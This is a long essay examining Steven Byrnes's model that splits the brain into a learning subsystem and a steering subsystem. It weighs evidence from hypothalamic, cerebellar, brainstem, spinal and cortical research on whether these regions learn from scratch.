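An experiment would refute Claim 2 if it showed that learning makes many independent changes, that it works for arbitrary cues, and that the changes are stored in the hypothalamus. None of these experiments shows all three. The hunger and aggression circuits store changes, but each seems to store very little. The cells that respond to arbitrary cues may be receiving predictions made elsewhere. Only the lateral hypothalamus has a serious chance of meeting all three conditions, and the evidence there fits both Byrnes's view and Sharpe's.

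Researchers may also lack a clear counterexample because they have looked so little. According to *AMPA Receptor Function in Hypothalamic Synapses*, researchers have studied the plasticity of excitatory synapses less in the hypothalamus than in regions such as the hippocampus, partly because its cell types are so mixed. The rapid stimulation that strengthens hippocampal synapses may weaken hypothalamic ones, so a standard experiment could miss a form of learning.

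A better test would be to delete the NMDA receptor, a molecule that many synapses need in order to strengthen, from the GABA neurons of the lateral hypothalamus before rats learn that a tone predicts food. The cells could still fire but would be less able to store new associations. Researchers have already deleted the receptor from AgRP neurons, and Walker and colleagues report that this prevents fasting from strengthening the inputs to those neurons and reduces both food intake and body weight. Normal learning in the rats would favour the view that the GABA neurons supervise learning elsewhere. If the rats learned poorly, that would favour the view that these neurons store the association themselves, provided that they still responded normally to food and still sent their usual signals to the dopamine system.

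If the test went against Byrnes, he could move the lateral hypothalamus, or some of its cells, into the Learning Subsystem, much as he took the thalamus and pallidum out of it in 2024. The basic division would survive, but the hypothalamus would no longer belong wholly to one subsystem, and Claim 3 would have to specify which hypothalamic cells supply innate drives. Even on the evidence available now, the lateral hypothalamus's contribution to fear learning depends on whether the rat has had experience of reward, so nobody could predict it from the genome alone.

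## What do the brainstem, spinal cord and cerebellum learn?

Claim 2 covers the brainstem as well as the hypothalamus. Much of the evidence about learning in the brainstem comes from reflexes, because researchers can trace a reflex from sense organ to muscle and look for the connections that change. Two of the best-studied cases also involve the cerebellum, which sits against the back of the brainstem but which Byrnes places in the Learning Subsystem.

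### Why the cerebellum counts as a learner

The cerebellum grows from the hindbrain, the part of the embryo that also forms the pons and medulla, so dividing the brain by position or age would group it with the brainstem. The best-known division of that kind is the triune brain, popularised by Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan in the 1960s and 1970s, which stacks a "lizard brain", a limbic system and a neocortex. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes admits that his picture resembles this theory, but he calls it rubbish, partly because it groups parts that neither work together nor develop together. He divides the brain only by whether a region learns from scratch. Learning in the cerebellum therefore fits his model, and is a problem only for a division between old and new anatomy.

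Byrnes has a separate argument for the cerebellum, based on its wiring, so he isn't simply reassigning every region that turns out to learn, which would be too easy a reply. The cerebellum's main input goes to about 50 billion granule cells, more than half the neurons in the human brain, which combine incoming signals in a vast number of ways. The genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so he doubts that it could specify each of these connections. He thinks that neighbouring granule cells mix their inputs at random, and that cells further along can use a random mixture only by learning which combinations are informative. The randomness is the weak point, because Byrnes's direct evidence for it comes from fruit flies, in which genetically identical animals have different connections in a comparable structure.

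### Blinking before a puff of air

Researchers can teach an animal to blink at a tone by playing it just before they blow a puff of air at the animal's eye. At first the animal blinks only at the puff. Later it closes its eye during the tone, and the lid is closest to shut when the puff is due. This takes hundreds of pairings, according to *Cerebellar contribution to the regulation of defensive states*, whereas a rat may avoid a food after a single illness.

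Animals that have lost the whole telencephalon, which includes the cortex and striatum, can still learn to blink at the tone. Removing only the cerebellum abolishes the learned blink. *A Longer Interstimulus Interval Yields Better Learning in Adults and Young Adolescents* cites both results as evidence that the cerebellum is necessary, and adds that people with cerebellar damage also learn the blink poorly.

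Information about the tone and the puff reaches the cerebellum by different routes. Signals from the tone travel along mossy fibres and excite granule cells, whose long axons, called parallel fibres, contact the Purkinje cells. These large neurons carry the output of the cerebellar cortex, the cerebellum's folded outer layer. Signals from the puff pass through the inferior olive, a cluster of cells in the medulla, and reach the Purkinje cells along climbing fibres.

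Purkinje cells inhibit the cerebellar nuclei, which are groups of neurons deep inside the cerebellum. When a climbing fibre fires, it changes the strength of the parallel-fibre synapses that were active shortly before. After training, the tone makes the relevant Purkinje cells fire less. This reduces their inhibition of the nuclei, whose activity then closes the eyelid through motor centres in the brainstem.

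Silva, Ramírez-Buriticá and colleagues (2024), in *Climbing fibers provide essential instructive signals for associative learning*, tested whether climbing fibres provide the teaching signal in eyeblink conditioning. They replaced the usual air puff to the eye with laser light that activated the fibres directly. The laser caused almost no blinking by itself, but over several days mice learned to blink at a visual cue that preceded it. When the researchers lengthened the interval between cue and laser from 300 to 500 milliseconds, the mice blinked later.

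Silencing the climbing fibres blocked learning completely. Even a slight drop in their signals, a side effect of making the fibres sensitive to light, stopped mice from learning with a real air puff. Stimulating the Purkinje cells directly could also train mice to blink, so activating the climbing fibres is not the only way to produce this learning artificially, but the fibres do seem to be essential for learning from an ordinary air puff.

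Eyeblink conditioning counts as learning by the three questions that separate learning from a mutable variable. The cue can be a tone, a light or direct stimulation of nerve fibres. Many quantities can change independently, because different cues activate different parallel fibres and a single Purkinje cell has thousands of parallel-fibre synapses. The cerebellum itself stores the result. Eyeblink conditioning also fits Byrnes's division of the brain, because the cerebellum learns from a supervisory signal that comes from the inferior olive in the brainstem.

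### How much of the blink ends up in the nuclei?

The cerebellar nuclei receive mossy fibres directly as well as the output of the Purkinje cells, so they could learn without the granule cells. Broersen, Albergaria and colleagues (2023), in *Synaptic mechanisms for associative learning in the cerebellar nuclei*, tested this in mice by stimulating the mossy-fibre endings in one of the nuclei with light as a cue before an air puff. The mice learned well-timed blinks. A drug that suppressed the granule cells did not impair this learning, although it did impair learning when the cue was an ordinary light or stimulation of mossy fibres in the cerebellar cortex.

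The team then trained other mice in the usual way for ten days and examined the same nucleus. It had more mossy-fibre endings and more inhibitory connections than in mice that had received the cue and puff at unrelated times. Mossy-fibre endings in the cerebellar cortex were no larger than in these comparison mice. Fully trained mice also keep part of the learned blink after losing the cerebellar cortex, which suggests that the nuclei store some of the memory.

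How much of the learned blink the cerebellar nuclei store is uncertain. *Memory Consolidation in the Cerebellar Cortex* argues that blinks in rabbits are slow enough for the cortex of the cerebellum to store most of what the animal learns. Schreurs, O’Dell and Wang (2024), in *The Role of Cerebellar Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability, Synaptic Plasticity, and Perineuronal Nets*, review conflicting counts of synapses in the nuclei. An earlier study of rabbits found longer excitatory synapses but no more of them, while a study of rats found more excitatory synapses but no more inhibitory ones. Some lesion experiments suggest that the nuclei shape the timing and size of the learned blink without generating it.

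Either answer leaves the memory inside the cerebellum, so the dispute does not affect Claim 2, but it matters for Byrnes's argument from wiring. If the cerebellar nuclei can learn a new cue through direct mossy-fibre input, a region can learn without a layer of randomly mixing granule cells. The absence of such a layer from most of the brainstem is then weaker evidence that the brainstem cannot learn.

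### Steadying the eyes

The vestibulo-ocular reflex keeps the view still when the head turns by turning the eyes the opposite way. Its shortest path has three neurons, running from the balance organ of the inner ear to the vestibular nuclei in the brainstem and then to the cells that move the eyes. *Spike burst-pause dynamics of Purkinje cells regulate sensorimotor adaptation* describes the reflex as purely feed-forward, meaning that it sends its command without using feedback about whether the eyes moved by the right amount. An error in the command would therefore recur with every turn of the head unless something adjusted the reflex.

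The adjustment depends on retinal slip, the movement of the image across the back of the eye when the eyes turn too far or not far enough. Signals about the slip reach the flocculus, a part of the cerebellum whose Purkinje cells inhibit neurons in the vestibular nuclei. New magnifying spectacles produce slip, and the reflex gradually strengthens until the image is steady again.

Early experiments on primates put the learned change in the vestibular nuclei, although the prevailing theory of the cerebellum predicted a change in the cerebellar cortex. *Synaptic Plasticity in Medial Vestibular Nucleus Neurons* reports that later work found at least two sites, one in each place. The cerebellum may need help from such a simple structure because the slip signal takes about 100 milliseconds to reach the flocculus. If the head shakes ten times a second, each shake also takes 100 milliseconds, so the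 error from one shake arrives during the next. Training works only below roughly this frequency, yet the reflex is accurate up to 25 shakes a second. *Memory Consolidation in the Cerebellar Cortex* proposes that learning needs to transfer to the brainstem only for these fast movements.

*Real-World-Time Simulation of Memory Consolidation in a Large-Scale Cerebellar Model* distinguishes two kinds of memory. One training session leaves a fragile memory in the Purkinje cells' synapses that fades within a day, while repeated sessions with rest in between build up a lasting one. *Long-Lasting Visuo-Vestibular Mismatch in Freely-Behaving Mice Reduces the Vestibulo-Ocular Reflex* gives evidence for a lasting change in the brainstem. After a long period in which the mice's vision did not match their head movements, their vestibulo-ocular reflex was weaker, and so were the synapses from the inner-ear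 nerve onto neurons in the vestibular nuclei. A separate study had found that a change at these synapses is enough to weaken the reflex persistently.

The brainstem stores the result of this learning, so it meets the condition about location, which the hypothalamic cases mostly left open. It does not meet the condition about arbitrary cues, because the input is always head movement and the error is always slip. The number of independent quantities is harder to judge. One number could set the strength of the reflex, but the reflex may need separate settings for slow and fast movements and for different directions. Voges, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Mechanisms underlying vestibulo‐cerebellar motor learning in mice depend on movement direction*, found that the same visual mismatch produced more learning when the head turned one way than the other. That may reflect different speeds of learning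 rather than separately stored values, and even if the values are separate, there would be few of them.

The adapted reflex is therefore a calibration and doesn't contradict Claim 2. The cerebellum, which is part of the Learning Subsystem, appears to train the vestibular nuclei, which Byrnes counts as part of the Steering Subsystem. The model's usual description leaves out training in this direction. Byrnes could move the vestibular nuclei to the Learning Subsystem, since they receive output from Purkinje cells much as the cerebellar nuclei do. But they also run a reflex that works without being taught, so they would fit poorly in a subsystem that starts out useless.

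### Barn owls that grow up with prisms

Byrnes's own example of a mutable variable in the brainstem is the alignment of the maps in the superior colliculus. Researchers have studied the equivalent alignment most closely in barn owls, which can catch prey in the dark by sound alone. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right, and the owl's midbrain uses this difference to map where sounds come from. This map lines up with a visual map in the optic tectum, the bird's counterpart of the superior colliculus. In mice, the superior colliculus makes the animal flee from looming shadows.

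From the 1980s, Eric Knudsen and his colleagues at Stanford University raised young owls in prism spectacles that shifted their view sideways, typically by 23 degrees. As a result, the owls' visual and auditory maps of space no longer matched. Over the following weeks, neurons in the tectum changed the sound direction to which they responded best until the maps agreed again. When the owls then turned towards a sound, they missed its source by about as much as the prisms shifted their view.

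The change occurred in the external nucleus of the inferior colliculus, one step before the tectum. This is where the midbrain first forms its map of auditory space. Incoming nerve fibres grew extra branches to new positions on the map. The old connections remained, but inhibition suppressed their effect.

The teaching signal came from vision, by way of the tectum. When the researchers destroyed a small part of the tectum in owls wearing prisms, the corresponding part of the sound map did not shift, but the rest shifted normally. The tectum therefore seems to correct the map place by place. Byrnes had guessed at a simpler mechanism, in which each gaze that misses its target shifts the map a little.

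His guess of about eight adjustable numbers allowed for a scale and an offset in the horizontal and vertical directions. A few such numbers could slide or stretch a whole map, but they could not keep one patch in place while its neighbours moved. The owl's map must have many quantities that can change independently, perhaps as many as the places it distinguishes. By Byrnes's second criterion, too, the map looks more like a learning system than like a count of fights won, since a larger map could plausibly locate sounds more precisely.

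Even so, the owl does not learn its map from scratch. Owls raised without sight still develop a map of auditory space, though a distorted one, so the genome and the ears provide a usable starting point. The circuit also learns only to match what an owl hears with where it sees the source. Nothing suggests that it could learn that a bell means food. It therefore meets the conditions about the number of quantities and the place of storage, but not the one about arbitrary cues.

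The result is a calibration with a great many settings, which doesn't fit neatly into either column of Byrnes's table. It resembles the "evolutionary pretraining" that he rejects for the cortex. Claim 2 still holds if "learning from scratch" keeps its strict meaning, but the result contradicts the looser idea that plasticity in the brainstem always adjusts just a few settings.

### What the spinal cord can store

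The spinal cord allows a cleaner test of where a change is stored, because a surgeon can disconnect it from the brain. Jonathan Wolpaw and his colleagues studied the stretch reflex, in which the cord makes a suddenly stretched muscle contract, as in the knee jerk. They rewarded some monkeys when the reflex was larger than usual and others when it was smaller. Over weeks, the reflex changed in the rewarded direction. They trained other monkeys on the reflex in one leg, stimulating the nerve electrically instead of stretching the muscle. When they later severed the cord under anaesthesia, the difference between the trained and untrained legs remained.

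Part of the memory was therefore in the cord, although the cord had not acquired it alone. In rats, damage to the pathway from the cortex to the spinal cord prevents this learning. The brain detects which kind of reflex brings a reward and gradually changes the cord to produce that kind. As with the vestibular nuclei, a learning system elsewhere trains a simple reflex circuit, and the circuit stores roughly how large one response should be.

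Evidence from people is less direct. *Simultaneous Brain–Cervical Cord fMRI Reveals Intrinsic Spinal Cord Plasticity* notes that this electrically triggered reflex differs between highly skilled and unskilled people, citing this as a sign that the cord can encode motor memories. Such comparisons can't show whether practice changed the cord or people with unusual reflexes were more likely to become skilled.

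Part of the spinal cord can also learn when it has no connection to the brain. *Learning about time within the spinal cord* reports experiments from a laboratory that works with rats whose cord has been cut. If a muscle in one hind leg of such a rat is shocked whenever the leg is extended, the cord learns the relation between the leg's position and the shock. The researchers also argue that neurons in the cord can store "an index of regularity", a record of how regularly stimulation arrives. This index is close to what Byrnes means by a mutable variable.

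### The neurons behind a learned leg position

Lavaud and colleagues (2024), in *Two inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall of spinal sensorimotor adaptation*, identified cells that make such learning possible in mice. In the experiment, as described in Medical Xpress' *Scientists discover groups of spinal cord neurons* (2024), two mice hung with their hind legs dangling, and their spinal cords received no input from the brain. When the first mouse's leg drooped too far, both mice received the same electrical stimulation at the same moment. Only the first mouse could avoid it by holding its leg up.

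Within ten minutes the first mouse kept its leg high, and the second did not. Both had received identical stimulation, so the difference came from the link between the stimulation and the leg's position, not from a general increase in excitability. When the researchers swapped the roles a day later, the mice that had learned still held their legs up, which shows that the cord had retained something overnight.

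The team then disabled six groups of spinal neurons. Mice did not learn without working inhibitory neurons near the back of the cord, which are marked by the gene *Ptf1a*. Silencing these cells the next day had no effect on the reversed task. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Spinal Cord Learns and Remembers Movements Autonomously*, these cells regulate which sensory signals get through, so that cues about the limb's position stand out.

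Renshaw cells, neurons near the front of the cord that inhibit motor neurons and are marked by the gene *En1*, had a different role. When the researchers silenced them on the second day, the mice behaved as if they had never learned. Exciting them while the mice repeated the original task made the legs reach the safe position 80% faster. Lavaud and colleagues report that manipulating Renshaw cells changes how the learned behaviour appears but not the adaptation itself, so the memory may be in other cells that act through them.

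Whichever cells hold the memory, they are in the cord, but the experiment gives less reason to think that the cord stores much. A single threshold for how high to hold the leg could explain the behaviour, and the cue is the leg's own position, which the cord already processes. Experiments on cats in the 1970s came closer to testing other cues. Researchers paired weak stimulation of one skin nerve with a strong shock, and the weak stimulation came to produce a larger withdrawal of the leg. But it had already produced a small withdrawal before training, so the pairing strengthened an existing reflex rather than creating a new association.

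After a complete cut of the spinal cord, training can restore stepping that supports the animal's weight. *Maladaptive spinal plasticity opposes spinal learning and recovery in spinal cord injury* attributes this to tuning networks in the lower cord that already generate alternating leg movements. *Spinal microcircuits comprising dI3 interneurons are necessary for motor functional recovery* shows that mice do not recover this stepping if one class of spinal neuron cannot send signals. Tuning these networks probably changes several quantities at once, but it adjusts a walking pattern that the genome supplied.

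### Where would the spinal cord go?

Byrnes's model covers only the brain. None of his four claims mentions the spinal cord, so spinal learning doesn't refute any of them as stated. But the cord is continuous with the brainstem and contains the same sort of innate reflex circuits, so if he had to assign it to one side, the Steering Subsystem would be the obvious choice. That subsystem would then have its own complete learning loop that needs no reward from the brain. The loop would include an error signal, a lasting change and later recall.

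These circuits plainly learn something, as do the vestibular nuclei and the owl's midbrain. Claim 2 could still hold, but Byrnes would have to defend it on the basis of what they can learn. In all these cases, experience adjusts a response or a map that the genome has already laid out. Of the cases here, only the conditioned blink attaches a response to an arbitrary cue, and that learning happens in the cerebellum.

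The spinal cord is a more awkward case for Claim 3, which traces all motivation to the Steering Subsystem. An isolated cord keeps a leg away from a shock even though it is cut off from the hypothalamus and brainstem. If this counts as motivation, Byrnes must either include the cord in the Steering Subsystem or accept an exception. He could reasonably answer that holding a leg above a threshold involves no motivation, since nothing in the cord compares plans or finds another way to reach the goal when the usual movement fails.

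## Does the cortex start out useless, or is it partly wired in advance?

Claim 1 says that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum are useless to the animal until they have learned. Most of the evidence on Claim 1 concerns the cortex, and much of it comes from researchers who describe some feature of the cortex as innate. They use that word for three different things:

- Innate architecture is the layout that development produces, such as which areas connect to each other and how many layers each one has.
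- Structure from spontaneous activity appears when immature neurons fire without any stimulus and the firing sorts out their connections. This needs no experience of the world, but it may need a learning rule.
- Innate useful output is a signal from the cortex that helps the animal before any learning has taken place.

Byrnes's model includes innate architecture and has room for structure from spontaneous activity. Only innate useful output contradicts Claim 1.

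### Byrnes's record of explanations

Byrnes gives four arguments for Claim 1 in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, and he puts the most weight on his own experience. For years he has tried to explain facts about the brain and behaviour on the assumption that these regions learn from scratch. For each ability he asks how the animal could have learned it, what signal indicated that it was right, and where that signal came from. He argues that the assumption excludes so many explanations that, if it were false, he would soon have reached a dead end. Instead he keeps finding explanations he thinks are good.

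This should persuade others less than it persuades him, since he judges the explanations himself. When he gets stuck, the model also lets him attribute an early ability to the brainstem or to learning in the womb. His other three arguments rely on evidence that others can check.

### What moves a newborn?

Under Claim 1, the brainstem and hypothalamus produce a newborn's useful behaviour. Byrnes cites John Morton and Mark Johnson, who wrote in 1991 that regions below the cortex seemed to control most of what newborns perceive and do. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph went further in 2023, arguing that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains this control slowly over the first year and beyond. In their view, researchers who study infants often credit the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces.

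If Blumberg and Adolph are right, Claim 1 gets strong support for human newborns, because a cortex that can't yet control movement has few ways to help. But a late start to cortical control doesn't show how that control begins, which is what Claim 1 is about. Cortical control of the hand could come late because infants need months of practice, which would be learning, or because the nerve fibres take months to mature on a schedule set by the genome, which would not. Humans are also born unusually helpless, whereas a foal stands and walks within hours of birth, so evidence from human infants doesn't show that every newborn mammal manages without its cortex.

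### One algorithm for the whole cortex?

Byrnes's third argument starts from cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm. The adult cortex handles vision, hearing, movement, language and planning. If one algorithm does all of this, the differences between areas must come from what each area receives and what it is trained to do. Byrnes compares the cortex to the transformer, a neural network design that engineers can train to produce text, images, music or robot movements. He can't see how uniformity could be true unless the cortex learned from scratch.

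Byrnes's main evidence for uniformity is anatomical. Older parts of the cortex have three layers and most of the human cortex has six, with gradual transitions between them. He argues that two unrelated algorithms would not have useful intermediate forms, but two versions of one algorithm with different settings would.

In 2014 Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued against cortical uniformity and listed ten computations that they thought different parts of the cortex perform. Byrnes (2020), in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, tried to show that one algorithm could account for all ten. For instance, he explained working memory as patterns of activity that fade slowly after use, and he assigned much of decision making to the basal ganglia, which include the striatum. He has since warned that the post contains mistakes and confusions. Marblestone now supports the division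 into learning and steering subsystems, so doubts about uniformity need not lead to rejecting that division.

Jan, the commenter who raised the cortical maps, objected that areas of cortex differ in both thickness and how they develop. Byrnes answered that even Jeff Hawkins, the best-known advocate of cortical uniformity, allows for variation, and Byrnes treated layer thickness as one of the algorithm's settings. This makes uniformity hard to test, because almost any difference between areas could count as a setting.

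Uniformity shows that the differences between adult areas could all come from learning, but it doesn't show that every area starts empty. Two copies of a neural network can run the same algorithm with different starting weights, and one of them could be useful from the beginning. This is what people mean when they describe evolution as pretraining. Claim 1 could also be true without uniformity, because many different algorithms could all learn from scratch.

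### Random mixing of signals

Byrnes thinks the cerebellum's granule cells mix their inputs at random, a design called pattern separation. He thinks the same kind of mixing occurs in the hippocampus and in layer 4 of many areas of cortex, where much of the input from outside arrives.

He illustrates pattern separation with a restaurant chain that wants to predict sales at a new site from figures such as local unemployment and grocery prices. An engineer could feed these figures straight into a neural network. With pattern separation, the engineer first mixes them in a great many random combinations. Some happen to be informative, and the network learns which ones to use. Training the mixing step too would usually work better, but that requires sending errors back through several layers of connections, which may be difficult or impossible for neurons. Training a single layer is much easier.

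If layer 4 does mix its inputs at random, the cells that receive the mixture have to learn from scratch, no matter how useful a head start would be.

Jan accepted this for the cerebellum and for the comparable structure in fruit flies but doubted it for the cortex. Because sensory areas contain orderly maps, neighbouring cells in layer 4 respond to similar things. A cell in the layers above would therefore get much the same input whichever of those neighbours it connected to, and evolution could rely on that. Jan added that the connections from layer 4 to those upper layers are not random, though learning could have produced some of the order. Layer 4 is also missing or faint in some areas, including the motor cortex. The argument is good for the cerebellum, where the cell numbers support Byrnes, and weak for most of the cortex.

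### How much wiring fits in a genome?

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four chemical letters and so carries two bits, which gives about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has very roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Picking one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of which neuron connects to which would need about 3,700 trillion bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even if the entire genome were used only to describe the 50 billion granule cells of the cerebellum, it would provide about an eighth of a bit per cell.

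Tony Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. In his 2019 critique of pure learning, he argues that the genome holds compressed wiring rules that give animals highly structured brains at birth, which is why they learn so quickly. A short rule such as "connect to cells that respond to neighbouring points in the visual field" can lay down billions of connections and produce a map of that field.

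The genome is therefore too small to list connections one by one, but it could still give part of the cortex a useful starting pattern if that pattern is simple enough to describe briefly. A crude face detector, which looks for two dark spots above a third, would take very little information, while a vocabulary or a knowledge of local plants would take far too much. The bottleneck is thus better evidence for Claim 4, which concerns learned concepts, than for Claim 1.

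The 2023 mouse atlas, which found a disproportionate share of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, is also relevant to what the genome can specify. Marblestone argues in *Asterisk* that a learning region needs only a generic, somewhat random scaffold and an algorithm to fill it in, while a region that teaches needs a lot of species-specific information.

The genome can use cell types to tell neurons apart and connect each type to different partners, so its instructions have to be coarser where there are fewer types. The count is therefore good evidence that the cortex contains less genetically specified detail for its size. But chemical gradients can also guide a growing fibre to the right place without any extra cell types, and a simple useful circuit might need only a few, so the atlas can't show that the cortex has no such circuits.

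### Cells that detect edges before the eyes open

Many neurons in the primary visual cortex respond best to an edge at a particular angle, such as vertical or horizontal. Jan asked why evolution would leave the cortex to discover edges, when there have been edges to see for as long as there have been eyes.

Jan's best evidence came from experiments in which researchers sewed animals' eyelids shut before the animals could see. When the researchers later recorded from the visual cortex, neurons already responded most strongly to edges at particular angles, the inputs from the retina were in their map-like order, and the inputs from the two eyes had separated. According to Jan, animals can more or less find their way around as soon as their eyes open.

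Byrnes asked whether this would still be true without retinal waves. Before the eyes open, cells in the retina fire spontaneously in waves that sweep across it. Neighbouring cells fire together, much as they would if an edge were moving past. Byrnes suggests that the waves are a kind of fake sensory data on which the cortex can train before real data arrive.

Jan replied that blocking the waves disrupts the visual cortex about as much as being born without eyes. Beta-2 knockout mice, which lack one component of an acetylcholine receptor, still have waves, but the waves are less well coordinated across space and time. These mice fail to follow moving stripes with their eyes, and their visual neurons respond to abnormal regions of the visual field.

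These results favour Byrnes because they suggest the visual cortex needs patterned activity to become useful. They also weaken the link between Claim 1 and experience. If the genome can generate training data, it can influence what the cortex learns before birth, and an animal can have a working edge detector when it first opens its eyes. Byrnes acknowledges in a footnote to the revised post that equating learning from scratch with uselessness at birth oversimplifies.

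Some structure may not depend on activity. Jan also cited work showing that neurons descended from the same parent cell in the embryo connect to one another more often than to unrelated neighbours, so the initial connections are not random. An experimenter could test Claim 1 by silencing all activity in the visual system from the start and looking for edge detectors. If they appeared anyway, no learning algorithm could have produced them, and the remaining question would be whether their output was useful.

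Jan and Byrnes moved closer to agreement as they argued. Jan had claimed that learning from scratch is computationally intractable, and Byrnes pointed out that he had trained a randomly initialised network on his laptop. It was a convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns everywhere in an image. Jan withdrew the strong claim but noted that engineers invented such networks because ones without built-in assumptions learned images poorly. Byrnes agreed that built-in assumptions matter, and said that they belong in the architecture and learning rule. Jan eventually accepted that a program could learn from scratch and end up working much as the brain does, and doubted that this strictly requires what evolution put into the cortex. Jan still thought that the real cortex uses shortcuts, some perhaps built into its initial connections.

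Jan's concession matters more to someone designing an AGI than the remaining disagreement does, because it implies that a machine could work without the brain's head start, even if the brain has one.

### Firing sequences in tissue without senses

Brain organoids are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. They have no eyes, ears or skin, so their activity can't come from experience of the world. In *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states* (preprint, January 2025), van der Molen, Spaeth and colleagues placed slices of human organoids on chips that record from up to 1,024 points at once.

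The neurons fired together in bursts of several hundred milliseconds, separated by quiet periods. In eight organoids, an average of 28% of the recorded units, which the researchers called backbone units, fired at least twice in every burst, and their relative timing stayed much the same from burst to burst. This pattern remained stable for hours, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the recorded spikes in a way that preserved average firing rates. Drugs that blocked excitatory synapses stopped both the bursts and the firing sequences within them.

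Slices of touch cortex from newborn mice showed similar sequences, but flat cultures of mouse cortical neurons that researchers had separated and left to reconnect haphazardly in a dish did not. This suggests that the sequences depend on how cortical tissue assembles itself.

The preprint attributes the sequences to an "innate preconfigured architecture". The published abstract, as recorded under van der Molen, omits the word "innate". UC Santa Cruz's press release, *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions for understanding the world* (2025), went much further. The experiments don't support the phrase "for understanding the world", because they don't connect any sequence to anything in the world.

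They show that the cortex has innate architecture, which Byrnes accepts, but not that this architecture is independent of learning. The human organoids had been growing for months, and their own activity could have changed their synapses during that time. The share of backbone units also fell with age in five of the seven human and mouse organoids that the team followed over time.

Sequences of neural activity that exist before experience could be useful later. Van der Molen and colleagues cite work showing that the mouse hippocampus, in the third week of life, produces sequences resembling those it later produces when the animal runs along a track. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki describes experience as matching events to patterns the brain already has, which are like nonsense words in a dictionary that gradually acquire meanings.

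Byrnes doesn't object to this. He compares it to the lottery ticket hypothesis in machine learning, the idea that a large network with random starting weights contains, by luck, smaller networks that suit a task, and that training picks them out. Buzsáki's picture fits Claim 1 because a dictionary of nonsense words is useless until something gives the words meanings.

### Monkeys that had never seen a face

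Adult monkeys and humans have patches of visual cortex that respond more to faces than to other objects. Many researchers have thought these patches are innate, because they lie in roughly the same places in every individual and because faces matter a great deal to social animals.

For *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and colleagues raised three macaques without letting them see a face. The people who fed and played with them wore welders' masks. The monkeys had toys and furry moving surrogates, and could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain. The researchers then scanned the monkeys' brains while showing them pictures, and compared the scans with those of four monkeys that had grown up normally.

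The normal monkeys had four or five face patches on each side of the brain. The face-deprived monkeys had weak, inconsistent face responses or none, but their regions for bodies and scenes were normal. They also had strong hand regions. On average, 311 cubic millimetres of their cortex responded more to hands than to objects, compared with 202 in the normal monkeys. Hands, both their own and their keepers', were among the body parts the face-deprived monkeys saw most. A general failure of visual development can't explain a deficit this specific.

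*Development of the macaque face-patch system* describes repeated scans of four infant macaques that lived with their mothers, two of them studied intensively from ten days old. The face patches were absent at first and emerged over several months, which is evidence against the possibility that raising monkeys without seeing faces destroyed patches present at birth. Slow maturation could also explain this emergence, but it can't explain why monkeys of the same age that hadn't seen faces lacked the patches. Together the two studies make a strong case that the patches are learned.

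Arcaro and his colleagues explain the consistent location of face patches without an innate face detector. Newborn macaques already have a map of the visual field throughout the visual cortex. Monkeys look directly at faces, so faces repeatedly activate the part of the map for the centre of gaze, and the patches form there. Literate people similarly develop a region for text in a consistent place, although writing is far too recent for evolution to have provided one. In a later review, *Universal Mechanisms and the Development of the Face Network* (2019), Arcaro, Schade and Livingstone argue that face processing develops by the same rules as the rest of the cortex, which supports both uniformity and Claim 1.

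*Face processing in animal models* reports that Japanese macaques raised for several months without seeing faces still preferred to look at them, whereas Arcaro's deprived monkeys did not. The two results remain hard to reconcile. Even if the preference is innate, it need not come from the cortex. Marblestone lists faces among the things that the superior colliculus, in the brainstem, detects without learning. If he is right, an innate preference would make infants look at faces and so give the cortex the examples it needs to learn from.

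*Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* reports that when people blind from birth felt 3D-printed faces, their lateral fusiform gyrus, which contains the main face area in sighted people, responded selectively. Blind adults have presumably touched faces and know what they are, so their cortex could have learned this selectivity. Vision can't have determined its location, though, which suggests that innate connections make that region the most likely place to learn about faces. Like the cortical maps, this finding narrows Claim 4 without refuting it.

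Artificial networks give another reason for caution about innate detectors. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every picture containing a face from the training data of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The network still developed units that preferred faces, though they were less specialised, and it could tell faces apart. A network can therefore learn to respond to things missing from its training data by learning about other things, and the same may be true of an animal that responds to faces without having seen one.

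### Mouse pups that call from outside the nest

Mouse pups separated from the nest make ultrasonic calls, and their mothers fetch them back. *Maternal experience alters brain-wide representation of infant cries* notes that a recording of the calls is enough to draw a mother towards the loudspeaker. Virgin females usually don't retrieve pups reliably, but they learn to after several days of living with a mother and her litter.

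Schiavo, Valtcheva and colleagues, in *Innate sensitivity and plastic mechanisms in auditory cortex for reliable maternal behavior* (2020), examined how the auditory cortex changes as female mice learn to respond to pup calls, which are series of short syllables. Experienced females retrieved pups when the gaps between syllables were anywhere from 75 to 375 milliseconds, and neurons in their auditory cortex responded across that range. In virgins with no experience of pup care, the neurons responded mainly to the most common gaps, and their behaviour was also more sensitive to calls with those gaps than to calls at other rates.

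This preference comes closer to innate useful output than anything else in the cortex considered so far. It is a preference for a sound that matters to mice, and females have it before they have cared for pups. Schiavo and her colleagues traced it to the cortex itself, where inhibitory inputs weaken quickly when calls repeat. NICHD, the US child health institute that helped fund the work, concluded that parents may be "hard-wired" to respond to certain cries.

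There are three ways to reconcile the finding with Claim 1. First, the virgins could have learned something from the calls of their own litters when they were pups, although mice begin to hear only towards the end of the period when pups call most. Second, the preference might be a general property of auditory cortex that suits many sounds. Evolution could then have shaped pups' calls to fit their mothers' hearing, and the cortex would have nothing specific to pups. Third, the preference was of little practical use to the virgins, since they did not recognise what the calls meant and did not reliably retrieve pups.

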